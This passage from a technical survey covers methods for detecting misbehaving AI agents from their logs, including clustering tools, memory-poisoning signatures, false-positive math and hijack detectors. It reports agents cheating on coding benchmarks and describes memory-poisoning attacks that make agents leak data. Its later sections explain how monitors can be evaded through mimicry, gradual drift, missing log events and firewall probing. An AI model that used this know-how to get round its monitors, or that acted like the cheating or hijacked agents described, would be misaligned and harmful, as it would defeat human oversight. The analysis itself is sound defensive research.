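| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Without the summaries, Hodoscope was no better than random reading on SWE-bench. Details such as project names probably separated similar actions, so two agents reading the history of different projects no longer appeared near each other. Comparing the groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where the result without the comparison also varied widely between repetitions (standard deviation 72). On the other two benchmarks, the cheating formed a cluster dense enough to find from within-group density alone.

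The counts make the search look somewhat easier than it would be in practice. They cover only the group where Zhong and colleagues already knew the misconduct had occurred, whereas a reviewer of Commit0 would have had 15 models to choose from. The SWE-bench count includes every use of `git log` or `git show` as a confirmed case, though an agent can use these commands for legitimate reasons. The misconduct was also fairly common, with about 17% of MiniMax-M2.5's actions on Commit0 counted as cases, so someone reading actions at random needed only about six attempts to find one.

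Hodoscope can miss rare misbehavior. If only one run contains it, its few points on the map won't form a visible cluster. Hodoscope can also miss misbehavior that is equally common in every group, because the subtraction cancels it out. If every model on Commit0 had copied to the same extent, comparing the models would not have revealed the copying, although comparing Commit0 with another benchmark might have.

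The instructions for writing the summaries forbid describing the content of successful results, so opening a version that contains the reference answer may look the same as opening a harmless one. An email to a colleague and an email to a stranger may also get the same summary. Because each point on the map is one action, the map can't show that an agent did ordinary things in the wrong order.

A reviewer who has found a cluster can use its actions to help a detector look for more. Zhong and colleagues chose six examples of cheating from the ImpossibleBench map and added them to the instructions of language models that judged whole runs. The weakest judge, GPT-4o-mini, improved from an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.68, but the strongest, GPT-5.4-mini, fell from 0.97 to 0.93. GPT-5.4-mini's recall at a 5% false-positive rate also fell, from 86% to 58%. The examples may have made it focus on those tricks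 and miss others, a risk with any signature taken from a few cases.

### Clusters of topics and clusters of behavior

Clustering can also expose repeated faults without a second group for comparison. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that embeds every step in a company's logs, groups the steps with k-means, and has a language model name each cluster from a small sample. The system is practical to run on millions of steps because the language model reads only the samples.

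Dar reports five faults that users found in production this way. One cluster of failed searches revealed a broken tool that returned "no matches" for valid search patterns. The agents had worked around it and often finished their tasks, so no single run looked like a failure. Another cluster contained steps outside the limits that users had set for an investigation, and each of those runs had also counted as a success. The other three clusters came from an expired password-like token, a program missing from the agents' environment, and agents that kept looking up the same unchanging facts.

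Only the second of these cases involved an agent doing something it wasn't allowed to do. The cases are anecdotes from the company that built Taxi, and Dar doesn't say how many clusters people read without finding anything. The cases therefore show that the method can work, but not how much effort it saves.

A harder problem is that an embedding reflects everything in a text, and most of the text in a log concerns the task. Dar shows this in 10,515 runs in which four agents judged whether warnings about security flaws were correct. Text-matching rules sorted the steps by behavior, such as tracing data through a program or recovering from an error. K-means on the embeddings, applied separately to the steps of each tool, sorted the same steps by subject, such as database queries, web forms or redirects. Agents that skip a check would be scattered across the K-means clusters.

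The task also affects which steps agents take. Dar counted how often each behavior occurred in each run and compared the counts by cosine similarity. Two different models investigating the same warning had an average similarity of 0.58. One model investigating two different warnings had a similarity of 0.29, barely above the 0.23 for unrelated runs. Clustering whole runs is therefore likely to group them by task, even when the labels describe behavior. Comparing agents on the same tasks, as Hodoscope does, removes much of this effect.

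Another remedy is to remove the subject before clustering. In a later experiment, Dar looked for small mistakes in the same runs. A program hid file names, paths and programming languages, and a model scored 11,760 sampled steps for signs of a mistake. Taxi then built categories from the 594 highest-scoring steps, with instructions never to base a category on the type of flaw or the project. One group of these categories covered agents that drew a conclusion from a failed or empty search, a recognizable fault that could recur on any subject. This happened 5.6 times per 1,000 steps with DeepSeek R1 and never in the sampled steps with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dar considers this part of Taxi experimental and doesn't report how accurate the categories are.

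### Grouping failures by cause

Even a cluster whose runs share no topic may mix several faults that lead to the same outcome. In ProbeAgent, Huang and colleagues therefore embed the written explanation of each failure instead of the run.

Explanations of agent failures all sound somewhat alike, so their embeddings are similar even when the failures have different causes. ProbeAgent subtracts the average embedding from each one to remove what they share. On twelve failures of three known kinds, this increased the gap between the average similarity within a kind and the average similarity between kinds from 0.05 to 0.16.

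ProbeAgent then links pairs of failures that seem to have the same cause. It accepts very similar pairs, rejects very different ones, and has a language model judge the closest pairs in between. But similarity isn't transitive, so links can form long chains of failures whose ends have little in common. When Huang and colleagues grouped all linked failures together, one group contained 650 of the 961.

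To prevent this, every group with more than one member must satisfy

d_in − d_out ≥ μ,

where d_in is the average similarity between members, d_out is the highest similarity between any member and any outsider, and μ is a chosen margin. If the members have an average similarity of 0.60 and the nearest outsider has a similarity of 0.55 to one of them, the difference is 0.05. A group that falls short loses its weakest links until it splits. With this rule, the 961 failures formed 505 groups instead of 23. The share of new failures that a model confirmed as belonging to their assigned group rose from 78.0% to 91.8%.

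A language model next writes a description of each group's shared error. The description must fit every member and none of the 15 most similar failures outside the group. This is a demanding test of whether a group is one misbehavior, because a vague description such as "the agent did not finish" would also fit those outside failures. In the full study of 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of model and framework, 536 of 565 groups received a description that passed. The same model wrote and checked the descriptions, but human annotators later agreed with most of the ones they saw.

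Of the 565 groups, 361 contained a single failure, which is no evidence of recurrence, and only 27 contained failures from more than one combination of model and framework. The largest had 15 failures. Some faults may be that specific, but the grouping also depends on the margin, μ. Raising μ from 0.02 to 0.05 increased the number of groups to 659 and reduced the number shared between combinations to 13.

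A cluster of explanations can also be wrong because the explanations in it are wrong. Huang and colleagues tested explanations by running new tasks with the same trigger but a different subject, and they ran enough to judge 94 explanations. For 20 of these, the same error recurred in at least two thirds of the new tasks. For 26 it recurred in fewer, and for 48 it did not recur at all. About half of the explanations therefore described an error that may never happen outside the original task, however convincing they looked in the log.

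Testing an agent on new tasks, as ProbeAgent does, comes closer than any similarity score to showing that a fault belongs to the agent and not to the topic. But ProbeAgent doesn't run similar tasks with the trigger removed, so an agent that fails to save its report in every new task may do so for reasons unrelated to the proposed trigger. In 565 of 1,451 rounds of test building, a reviewing model found a shortcut that would have earned a pass without the intended work. ProbeAgent rejects such tests or sends them back for repair, so it also excludes many opportunities to cheat.

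### Fixed and discovered categories

Investigators can also start from a list of known faults, such as MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems. Dar notes that researchers build most such taxonomies at least partly by hand and intend them for agents in general, not for one company's logs.

Huang and colleagues compared the groups they discovered with a fixed list of eight categories on the same 961 failures. The fixed list left only five failures without a category. But its largest category, incomplete work, contained 264 failures that ProbeAgent had divided among 163 groups. In some of these failures the agent had planned an action and never taken it, while in others it had finished the work and never delivered the file. These errors would need different fixes, but a search for "incomplete work" would return both.

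Fixed categories are better for counting. Two companies that use the same list can compare how often each fault occurs. A fault that happens only once still gets a label. Discovered groups can change whenever someone adds runs or adjusts a setting, as the jump from 565 to 659 groups shows. But a fixed list doesn't cover misbehavior that its designers didn't foresee, and it may fit old agents better than new ones.

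Taxi combines the two by freezing the discovered clusters and assigning later steps to them. K-means assigns every new step to the nearest cluster, so it would put a new kind of misbehavior in an existing category. Written definitions avoid this because the model that assigns steps can label a step "none of these". If unassigned steps accumulate, they may be worth clustering again.

Developers who understand a fault can also turn it into a permanent check in Taxi, either as a database search or as a yes-or-no question for a model. They can list runs known to contain the fault, and Taxi reports an error if the check misses any of them. This test doesn't measure how many runs without the fault the check would flag.

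## When a matching trajectory is innocent

A trajectory can match a signature exactly and still be innocent, as in run D, where a user had asked the agent to find out who introduced a bug. Whether an action counts as misbehavior often depends on who authorized it, what it was for, or a single value in its arguments. Logs often leave these out. TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader*, a vendor's commentary on the OpenTelemetry conventions, points out that the conventions cover an agent's ID, name and version but not who authorized it to act or under what constraints.

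### A step that every leak requires

Some signatures describe a precondition of harm, a step the harm can't happen without, but this can be weak evidence of harm. A thief has to enter a building to steal from it, but the people who work there also have to enter it to do their jobs.

Leong (2026) measured this difference in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants an instruction in the notes that an agent keeps between sessions, and the agent follows it later. In most of Leong's experiments, the agent emailed an outsider. The signature uses only the names and order of the tool calls, so it matches any run in which the agent reads from memory and later sends an email.

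In one set of experiments, only the stored notes contained the outsider's address, and the agent could read them only through a logged tool. The agent retrieved the notes before all 289 successful leaks, which covered 87 scenarios and four models and included some leaks through document sharing instead of email. This order is almost logically necessary, because the agent can't use an address it hasn't read. The count alone is also weaker evidence than it seems, because runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike. When Leong counted scenarios instead of runs, none of the eight groups of experiments could rule out exceptions in 10% of leaks.

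In 2,520 sessions with attacked agents, the signature flagged 1,879 of 1,919 successful leaks (98%) and only 40 of the 601 sessions without a leak (7%). A classifier with 19 features did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.99, but on feature combinations missing from the training data it did no better than always guessing "leak". The sessions contained only 22 different combinations, so almost every test session had an exact copy in the training data. A simple table listing the usual label for each combination did as well as the classifier.

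A bigger problem was that the comparison group included no ordinary work. All 601 sessions without a leak had also involved an attack, which a defense or the agent itself had stopped, so they couldn't be used to estimate how often ordinary work matches the signature.

### How often ordinary work matches

Leong then ran 4,160 harmless sessions with 13 models. The agents' memories held up to five ordinary facts, such as meeting times and project deadlines. Their task was to look up what they needed and email the team. The classifier flagged every session in which an agent read a stored fact before sending an email, and no others. Its false-positive rate was 24.7% when the instructions made reading memory optional and 57.6% when they required it.

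The rates also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models usually checked their memory before sending an email, and the classifier flagged 76% to 100% of their sessions. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 sent emails without checking, and the classifier flagged none of their sessions. An agent that checks its facts is therefore more likely to be flagged. These habits also depend on the tools. When GPT-4.1 could search its memory by meaning instead of requesting a fact by its exact name, it searched before sending in 82.5% of harmless sessions.

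Even a match in an attacked session doesn't prove that anything leaked. In a small test with 20 sessions per model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini matched the signature every time but emailed only the legitimate recipient.

### What a match is worth when real cases are rare

Let π be the share of runs that are real cases, R the detector's recall and F its false-positive rate. Flagged real cases then make up πR of all runs, and flagged innocent runs make up (1 − π)F, so

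precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

For Leong's detector, R is 0.98 and F is at best 0.247. If 1% of runs are attacks,

precision = 0.0098 / (0.0098 + 0.2445) = 3.85%.

In 10,000 runs, the detector would flag 98 of the 100 attacks and 2,445 of the 9,900 innocent runs, or about 25 false alarms for every attack detected. The next table shows the formula's results for other cases, with recall still at 98%.

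| False-positive rate | Precision if 0.1% are attacks | If 1% are attacks | If 10% are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.9% | 49.7% | 91.6% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 16.5% | 68.5% |
| 24.7% | 0.4% | 3.9% | 30.6% |
| 57.6% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 15.9% |

People tend to consider only the false-positive rate and overlook π, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson warned intrusion-detection researchers about it in 2000. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the field still had no clear idea of how low the false-positive rate needs to be.

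Rearranging the formula gives the highest false-positive rate that still achieves a chosen precision P:

F = πR(1 − P) / ((1 − π)P).

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict unethical actions before they happen, calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of unethical cases and at least 70% of its alarms are correct. If 8% of all cases are unethical, as the benchmark assumes, a monitor that only just meets both conditions has a false-positive rate of 2.8%. The rate would have to be 0.32% if 1% of cases were unethical, and 0.03% if 0.1% were. The 8% comes from estimates of how many user requests are malicious, but agents may misbehave much less often. Anthropic's July review, for example, found incidents in six of 141,006 runs.

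### Which innocent runs a test includes

Published tests rarely reflect such low rates. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations, including those of TraceAegis, Trajectory Guard and TrajAD. In test sets that included both normal runs and attacks or anomalies, the attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the runs, and no evaluation varied that share.

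They then tested their own detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 artificial runs. One detector combined counts of each tool with ten general measures, such as run length. It had an AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of runs were attacks, only 7.6% of its alarms would be correct. The result also depended on which innocent runs they counted. Some were "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks.

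| Innocent runs in the test | Share flagged | Precision if 2% are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs only | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| 73% ordinary, 27% hard negatives | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Hard negatives only | 38.7% | 3.9% |

A detector's false-positive rate therefore depends on the mix of work the agents do. Leong's signature would cause few false alarms for agents that rarely use memory, but many for agents that answer customers from stored notes.

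### Events missing from the log

When a framework inserts memories itself, the log contains no retrieval call. In Leong's comparison using GPT-4.1, the detector flagged all 39 successful leaks with a logged memory tool but none of the 57 in which the framework inserted the memory.

The retrieval step was missing because the memory store didn't contain the planted instruction, not because the agent decided to skip it. In a later experiment, the agent retrieved the instruction from the store in all 108 runs where it was in both the store and the context, and never when it was only in the context. Leong then withdrew the earlier explanation that agents stopped consulting memory because they already had the information in their context.

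A signature can also match a real leak by accident. In another experiment where the instruction arrived without a logged retrieval, the agents leaked 40 times. In 12 of these cases, they had looked up an unrelated fact before sending, and that lookup made the run match the signature.

Logging more events would raise recall without making a match more convincing. According to Greptime (2026), version 1.40 of OpenTelemetry's conventions added a separate record for retrieval. OpenTelemetry also allows developers to apply its agent conventions to operations that the framework performs locally, so a developer could record each memory that the framework inserts. That would restore the missing step to the log, but it would do so for innocent runs too.

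Recording the contents of each call provides more evidence. In the experiment with 40 leaks, many agents saved something to memory before sending, so Leong repeated the experiment with the saved text in the log. In all 37 leaks that followed a save, the agent had saved the planted instruction. Without the text, the pattern "save, then send" is weak evidence, because it also occurred in 22 of 33 harmless sessions (67%).

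A matching trajectory can also be innocent when one step did use another's output. In one set of 100 harmless sessions, the agent looked up a stored contact and then emailed that person. All 100 matched the signature, and a dependency graph would correctly connect the two steps, just as it would in an attack. The difference is who put the address in memory, which a log would have to record separately. Leong did not test a detector with that information.

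### Adding the recipient or the user's request

Leong recommended using the signature as a first filter, then checking whether the recipient was outside the company. On the 4,160 harmless sessions, this check separated innocent runs from attacks perfectly, but only because all of those sessions involved email to colleagues.

Leong therefore ran 200 more harmless sessions in which agents were asked to email a client, supplier or auditor. The agents sent 129 of these emails. The recipient check flagged all of them because they all went to outside recipients. Requiring both the signature and an outside recipient still flagged 58, or 45%. Leong withdrew the recommendation and says no setup in the study is ready to deploy.

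A more specific permission could work better than "inside" or "outside". If the framework had a list of the clients each employee's agent may contact, the check would let most of those 129 emails through. Somebody would have to keep the list up to date, however, and the check wouldn't catch an agent that sends the wrong file to a permitted client.

Another option is to compare the agent's actions with the user's request. AlignmentCheck, the detector that Cai and colleagues used for comparison, has a language model read the request and the agent's tool calls and judge whether the latest action serves some other goal. Abbasi and colleagues ran it with two models. The precision figures again assume that 2% of runs are attacks.

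| Model and benchmark | Attacks flagged | Innocent runs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

The best result is much better than Leong's signature could achieve at the same attack rate, but two out of three alarms would be false. It may also be optimistic, because Meta had evaluated AlignmentCheck's instructions on AgentDojo. On AgentDrift, which includes the hard negatives, the same Claude model flagged almost a third of innocent runs. Knowing the request helps a monitor, but it can still misjudge which actions serve that request.

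### The same signal in different frameworks

A warning sign in one framework can be a good sign in another. Ma and colleagues labeled runs from 126 configurations, each pairing one framework with one model. Of these, 119 had enough successes and failures to test whether the error rate, meaning the share of steps that produced an error, was related to solving the task. A lower error rate went with success in 47 configurations and with failure in 48. The rest showed no clear direction.

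Their explanation is that errors mean different things in different workflows. Many errors may mean that the agent is gradually repairing its work in a framework built around quick cycles of editing and testing, but that it is stuck in one that encourages long exploration. The data can't confirm this, partly because the configurations solved different sets of tasks, which may have been easier for some configurations than for others.

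Run length was more consistent. Shorter runs were associated with success in 111 configurations and with failure in four, though the strength of the relationship varied. The framework explained 64% of this variation and the model family 10%. With 43 frameworks, randomly shuffling their names would still explain about a third, but 64% is well above what shuffling produced. For the error rate, the framework explained 36% of the variation, which chance could easily produce. The study therefore shows that errors mean different things in different configurations, but not that the framework is responsible.

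These results concern success at coding tasks, not misbehavior, but investigators may be tempted to use the same signals. Testing after an edit was associated with success in only 50 of 86 configurations and with failure in 33, so an agent that submits its work without testing it isn't necessarily careless, even if it looks that way. The agents' full access to the tests in the benchmark may have contributed to this result.

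### Recognizing the agent instead of the act

Training a detector on a mixture of agents carries a related risk. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) studied whether an agent's habits reveal its "stack", the combination of model, framework and settings. They described each of 111 stacks with eight numbers, such as the share of steps spent reading files and how often the agent switched between kinds of action. The numbers excluded tool names and whether the agent succeeded.

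Researchers split 413 software projects into two halves and calculated a profile for each stack on each half. For a given profile, the most similar one in the other half belonged to the same stack 85.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% by chance. Among the 107 stacks that shared a framework, the figure was 85.5%, so the profiles reflected more than the framework. In a separate test with 16 stacks, similar profiles matched across programming languages 90.3% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance.

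The stacks did not all work on the same mix of tasks, which may have made them easier to match across projects. Each profile averages many runs, so identifying a stack from a single run would be harder.

One model produced most of the misbehaving runs in Zavrak's training set, so a detector trained on them could score well by recognizing that model. The AgentDojo runs that Abbasi and colleagues used have a similar problem, because one version of GPT-4o produced 81.3% of the hijacked ones. A detector that recognizes the model would flag that model's innocent runs and miss the same misbehavior by another model. To check for this, researchers can test the detector on innocent runs by the model that misbehaved and on misbehaving runs by models that weren't in the training set.

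Changing a setting can also make the same model look different. When Badertdinov and Golubev raised Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning effort from low to extra high, the share of runs in which it inspected the project's changes after its last edit rose from 12.7% to 66.8%. Their category for such inspections includes `git show`. A detector that had learned to treat these commands as unusual could therefore raise many false alarms after such a change.

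### Adjusting a detector to its surroundings

Ma and colleagues recommend fitting thresholds to each configuration's past runs. Experiments by Abbasi and colleagues show how much this matters and where it stops helping.

One experiment imitated the arrival of new tools by hiding tool names from the detectors. With every name hidden, the false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66% for the detector based on tool counts, and from 4.5% to 74% for a neural network that read the sequence of tools. The network had a special input for unknown tools, but that input had not been used in training. Replacing a fifth of the tool names with "unknown" during training kept its false-positive rate between 5% and 7%. But with all names hidden, its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks attacks above innocent runs, still fell from 0.94 to 0.79.

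They also tried moving the threshold after a change of domain, such as from banking to medicine. They took 200 unlabeled runs from the new domain and set the threshold so that the detector flagged the same share of runs as before. This lowered the first detector's false-positive rate from at least 50% in every new domain to an average of 22% to 31%. But when they assumed that 2% of the runs were attacks, the neural network found only 12% to 27% of those attacks at the new threshold.

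A new threshold is useless if the detector no longer scores attacks higher than innocent runs. The detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on AgentDrift did about as well as guessing on AgentDojo, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52. One detector, which read the full text of each step, reached 0.996 when they trained it on AgentDojo instead. On AgentDrift it had learned quirks of the artificial data. For example, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary training runs but only 5% of attacked ones. A developer therefore needs labeled runs from the new setting to find out whether the detector still works there.

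### Using a match to start a review

Investigators had similar trouble with attackers who misuse legitimate programs already installed on a computer. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for this misuse that produced far more false positives than its developers expected. They advise against letting such a system raise alerts directly, or at least against doing so without first filtering out commands known to be harmless.

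A match can still help a reviewer decide which runs to read. It multiplies the odds that a run is a real case by R/F, which for Leong's detector is 0.98/0.247, or about 4. If 1% of runs are attacks, a match raises the odds from 1:99 to about 4:99, so a matching run is still probably innocent. But a reviewer who read only the flagged runs would read 2,543 of 10,000, about a quarter, and see 98 of the 100 attacks.

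A second check can raise precision further. If it flags 90% of the 98 attacks and 5% of the 2,445 innocent runs, about 88 attacks and 122 innocent runs remain, for a precision of 42%. However, the 5% rate has to hold among innocent runs that have already matched. If an agent writes to clients all day, most of those runs would involve an outside recipient, so checking for an outside recipient would remove very few of them.

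The reviewer also needs the user's request, the agent's permissions, the arguments of the important calls and the origin of the data in those arguments, none of which are in the signature. In run D, the request alone is enough to clear the agent. Cleared runs are worth keeping as hard negatives, because a test made up of them shows how a detector handles the legitimate work it is most likely to flag by mistake.

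## What it would take to evade trajectory matching

Just as an innocent run can match a signature, a misbehaving run can fail to match one. An agent can reword a message at no cost, but changing what it does might stop the misbehavior from working. This is the main reason to expect behavior to be harder to disguise than wording, and the argument has four premises:

1. A given harm requires certain effects.
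2. Those effects leave events in the log.
3. The representation keeps those events.
4. Innocent runs lack them.

If all four are true, every harmful run contains something that a detector can look for and that innocent runs don't have. The first depends on how the harm is defined, and the third depends on how the representation is designed. The second and fourth are assumptions about what the company logs and what its agents normally do.

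### Testing the premises

A narrowly defined harm requires a particular effect. For example, a customer list can't reach an outsider unless something transfers it to them. But such a harm rarely requires a particular route, so the claim that attackers can't easily change an attack's causal path is most plausible when few routes exist. The claim is weakest for vague harms, such as deliberately doing poor work, which have no single necessary effect. It also fits omissions badly, where the harm is that something didn't happen.

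Researchers often take complete logs for granted. In *Timestamps Are Not a Time Model*, Heinzl and Nissl (2026) reviewed 38 papers on recent detectors for individual computers. Of these, 28 trusted the recording software or the stored logs, or declared tampering out of scope. None stated which of its conclusions would still hold if somebody deleted, delayed or forged records.

Heinzl and Nissl distinguish between an attacker who might act in a way that looks innocent, which leaves an accurate record, and one who might tamper with the record, after which even a correct analysis can give a false answer. A company can make tampering harder by storing the log where the agent can't write to it. But records also go missing by accident, for example when the logging software reaches its capacity.

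Monitoring a tool as it runs can reveal effects that the tool call doesn't show. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a system that intercepts system calls and network requests while a tool runs. It allows or denies each one based on the tool and the model's response that led to the tool call. A record of these system calls and requests would still not show what happened on other computers.

A detector can score well even if its representation of a trajectory leaves out the events that matter. Abbasi and colleagues found that several of their detectors relied on the length of tool results, which an attacker who plants text in those results can influence. When they changed only that length, recall fell from 77% to 3% for a detector based on tool counts and general measures, from 68% to 0% for a network that read the sequence of tools, and from 80% to 53% for a detector that used step embeddings.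 They didn't check whether the altered attacks would still work. But the harm doesn't require tool results of a particular length, so these detectors had partly learned an accidental pattern in the test data.

*Provenance-based Intrusion Detection* (2018) states the assumption behind anomaly detection, that intrusions are highly correlated with abnormal behavior. Glass-Vanderlan, Iannacone and colleagues (2018) warn in *A Survey of Intrusion Detection Systems Leveraging Host Data* that attacks can hide among normal activity when that activity varies a lot. The same warning applies to agents with open-ended tasks, because their innocent runs vary a lot.

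A monitor's baseline for normal behavior can also shift. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) analyzes monitors that continually update their baseline from the most recent w time steps. After a sudden, lasting change, such a monitor's chance of raising an alarm exceeds its ordinary false-alarm rate for only w steps, because the change then becomes part of the baseline. The paper also proves that, for any monitor of this type, a hostile agent could gradually influence the other agents without detection, up to a limit that depends on the system.

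Requiring a person to approve every update makes this kind of drift harder, but it takes work. After Dang replaced a fifth of an agent's tools, adding 350 approved sequences to the firewall took an estimated 8.75 hours of an analyst's time and reduced the failure rate for harmless tasks from 24% to 3.8%.

### Which changes each rule absorbs

The seven rules for matching two runs differ in how much variation they allow. In this table, an idle step is one that contributes nothing to the misbehavior.

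| Rule | New wording | Different tools | Different order | Idle steps | What can still break the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | No | No | No | No | Almost any change |
| Identical tool sequence | Yes | No | No | No | One extra step |
| Same up to reordering | Yes | No | Yes, if the steps are independent | No | One extra step |
| Same up to steps without effect | Yes | No | Yes, if the steps are independent | Yes | An extra step that changes something |
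| Same flow of data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | A transfer that the log doesn't show |
| Same effect on the world | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | A slightly different end state |
| Same underlying cause | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | A log that suggests a different explanation |

With event labels, the rules that compare tool names would also match after a change of tool, provided the labeler recognizes both tools. The table describes rules that work as intended, so a program that has to infer data flow or cause will match in fewer cases than the table shows.

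Three kinds of misbehavior are hard to detect with any of the seven rules. One is misbehavior whose effects or steps are not logged, as when a framework inserts a memory without recording a retrieval. If the missing event is the one that identifies the misbehavior, a more tolerant rule would not help.

Another way to evade matching is to spread the conduct over several runs or agents, so that each log contains only a fragment. Comparing single logs is then too narrow, however good the matching rule is. Host security has the same problem with attacks spread over time. Heinzl and Nissl describe a detector called CrossGuard that examines 15 minutes of activity at once, although the steps of the attacks in its industrial test environment were 45 to 75 minutes apart.

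The last is harm done entirely through ordinary steps, such as sending a permitted type of file to the wrong permitted client. Such a run also matches legitimate work, and a more tolerant rule can't separate the two.

### Why a wider match raises false alarms

An investigator can loosen a signature to miss fewer cases, for example by allowing more steps between two events. Every run that matched before will still match, so neither recall nor the false-positive rate can fall, and the false-positive rate usually rises.

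Suppose 50 of 10,000 runs are real cases. A narrow signature flags 30 of them and 50 benign runs, so its precision is 37.5%. A wider signature flags 40 real cases and 400 benign runs. It finds ten more cases but raises 350 more false alarms, which lowers precision to 9.1%.

There is also a limit that no choice of threshold can overcome. Let M(x) be the share of misbehaving runs with the representation x, and N(x) the share of innocent runs with it. The distance between the two groups is

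d = ½ Σ |M(x) − N(x)|,

where the sum covers every possible representation. If both groups have the same mix of representations, d is 0. If they never share one, d is 1. Any detector that sees only the representation must satisfy

recall ≤ false-positive rate + d.

If d is 0.10 and the investigator can tolerate a false-positive rate of 1%, recall can't exceed 11%. Successfully imitating normal work brings d close to zero.

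The limit applies to one representation at a time. Adding information, such as the arguments of each call, can raise the distance d but never lower it, and the reverse is true of merging labels. In practice a richer representation needs more training data, so a detector may not benefit from the larger distance.

### How intrusion detection met the same problem

In 1996, Forrest and colleagues detected several known break-ins by examining short windows of system calls, but nobody in those tests was trying to fool the detector. In 2002, Wagner and Soto published what they called mimicry attacks. According to *Mimicry Resilient Program Behavior Modeling with LSTM based Branch Models* (2018), they reworked an existing attack by hand so that its system calls would look normal to an existing detector. Later researchers developed the idea further. Glass-Vanderlan and colleagues note that detectors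 based on short sequences are easier to bypass than those based on longer ones.

It was less clear how general the result was. *Analyzing and Improving Performance of a Class of Anomaly-based Intrusion Detectors* argues that mimicry had exposed the weakness of one way of encoding behavior, but had not shown that the same type of detector would fail with a better encoding. The limit above supports this reading, since d can be near zero for one encoding and large for another.

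Researchers therefore recorded more detail. Some added the arguments of system calls, which improved detection but in one case took about ten times as much computation. The branch-model paper recorded branches, the points where a running program jumps to a different instruction. In one example, a call that did real work and a call of the same type that did nothing first differed at the 23rd branch. The paper concludes that more detailed observation leaves less room for mimicry, but that any model of program behavior remains vulnerable to it in theory.

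*Provenance-based Intrusion Detection* claims that if a whole system's activity is recorded completely, the graph of an intrusion must differ from the graph of legitimate activity. Five years later, Goyal and colleagues published mimicry attacks on detectors that use such graphs. Heinzl and Nissl report that these attacks evaded every detector in the study without changing what the attack achieved. Both results can be true because a detector compares a summary of the graph, and the summary may omit the difference. Heinzl and Nissl also cite an analysis of public detection rules in which small changes to a command or process evaded many of the rules.

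Newer detectors have done better against the same attacks. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) reports only a modest loss of accuracy, and the attacks did not conceal the malicious behavior. *ProvAgent* (2026) reports stable results on one dataset. Its detector learns what is normal for each kind of program or file, so adding harmless activity that is unusual for that kind can make an attack easier to spot. But both tests reused a method that Goyal and colleagues developed against earlier detectors, so an attacker who had studied the new ones might do better.

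### Robustness tests of a firewall for agents

Dang's firewall blocks tool calls whose order or parameters don't fit earlier harmless runs. It is one of the few trajectory detectors whose developer tested it against attackers who adapt. The table gives the share of attempts that got through.

| Test | Got through |
|---|---|
| 1,000 recombined runs, checking only the order of calls | 1.4% (14 runs) |
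| Those 14 runs, with parameter checks | 0% (95% interval 0% to 23.2%) |
| 500 reworded text values, with loose limits on text | 18% |
| Reworded text values, with exact matching for sensitive parameters | 0.4% |
| Attacker who knew 10% of the harmless training runs | 0% |
| Attacker who knew 50% of them | 0.3% |
| Attacker who knew 90% of them | 0.8% |
| Attacker who could observe 100 of the firewall's decisions | 1.2% (95% interval 0.6% to 2.1%) |

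Checking the order of calls stopped nearly all the recombined runs. However, a program had generated them without knowing which orders were permitted, so the 1.4% measures how often such runs fit by coincidence. That figure also reflects a very restricted agent, since the customer-service automaton permitted 142 paths and only three ended with the tool for reading the database.

Fourteen runs are too few to show that the parameter checks are reliable. Zero successes in 14 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of almost one in four. The same kind of check also let through 18% of the reworded values. If each run had independently had an 18% chance of passing, all 14 would still have failed about 6% of the time. The two tests used different kinds of text, so the 18% rate may not apply to these runs, but 14 failures don't rule it out.

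Keeping the permitted order secret offers little protection. In the last test, the attacker's probes recovered 88% of the transitions that the firewall allowed from a given state, so the defense depended mostly on the parameter checks. Exact matching makes these checks much stricter, but the 0.4% rate depends on somebody having listed every sensitive parameter. If the list is incomplete, Dang expects the rate to stay at 18%.

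Dang also assumes that the training runs are clean and that every call passes through the firewall. Even if both assumptions hold, an attacker may be able to do harm using only permitted steps and parameters. Dang suggests limiting how often an agent can repeat a step and watching for unusual volumes of activity.

### Three different situations

How much these limits matter depends on whether anything is pushing the behavior away from the detector.

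Misbehavior often recurs without any attempt to evade detection. An agent that copies a stored answer may do it again because the same opportunity arises. The second run will differ from the first in wording, tools and order, but nobody chose those differences to avoid a match, so a representative sample of repeats gives a fair estimate of recall. Most of the evidence for trajectory matching concerns this situation or attacks that were not designed to evade the detector.

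Average recall is a poor guide to how well a detector stops an outside attacker, who can choose among variants and needs only one that works. If a detector catches 95% of variants and an attacker makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. But failed attempts can raise alarms, and an attacker who can only plant text for an agent to read has to rely on the agent to carry out the plan.

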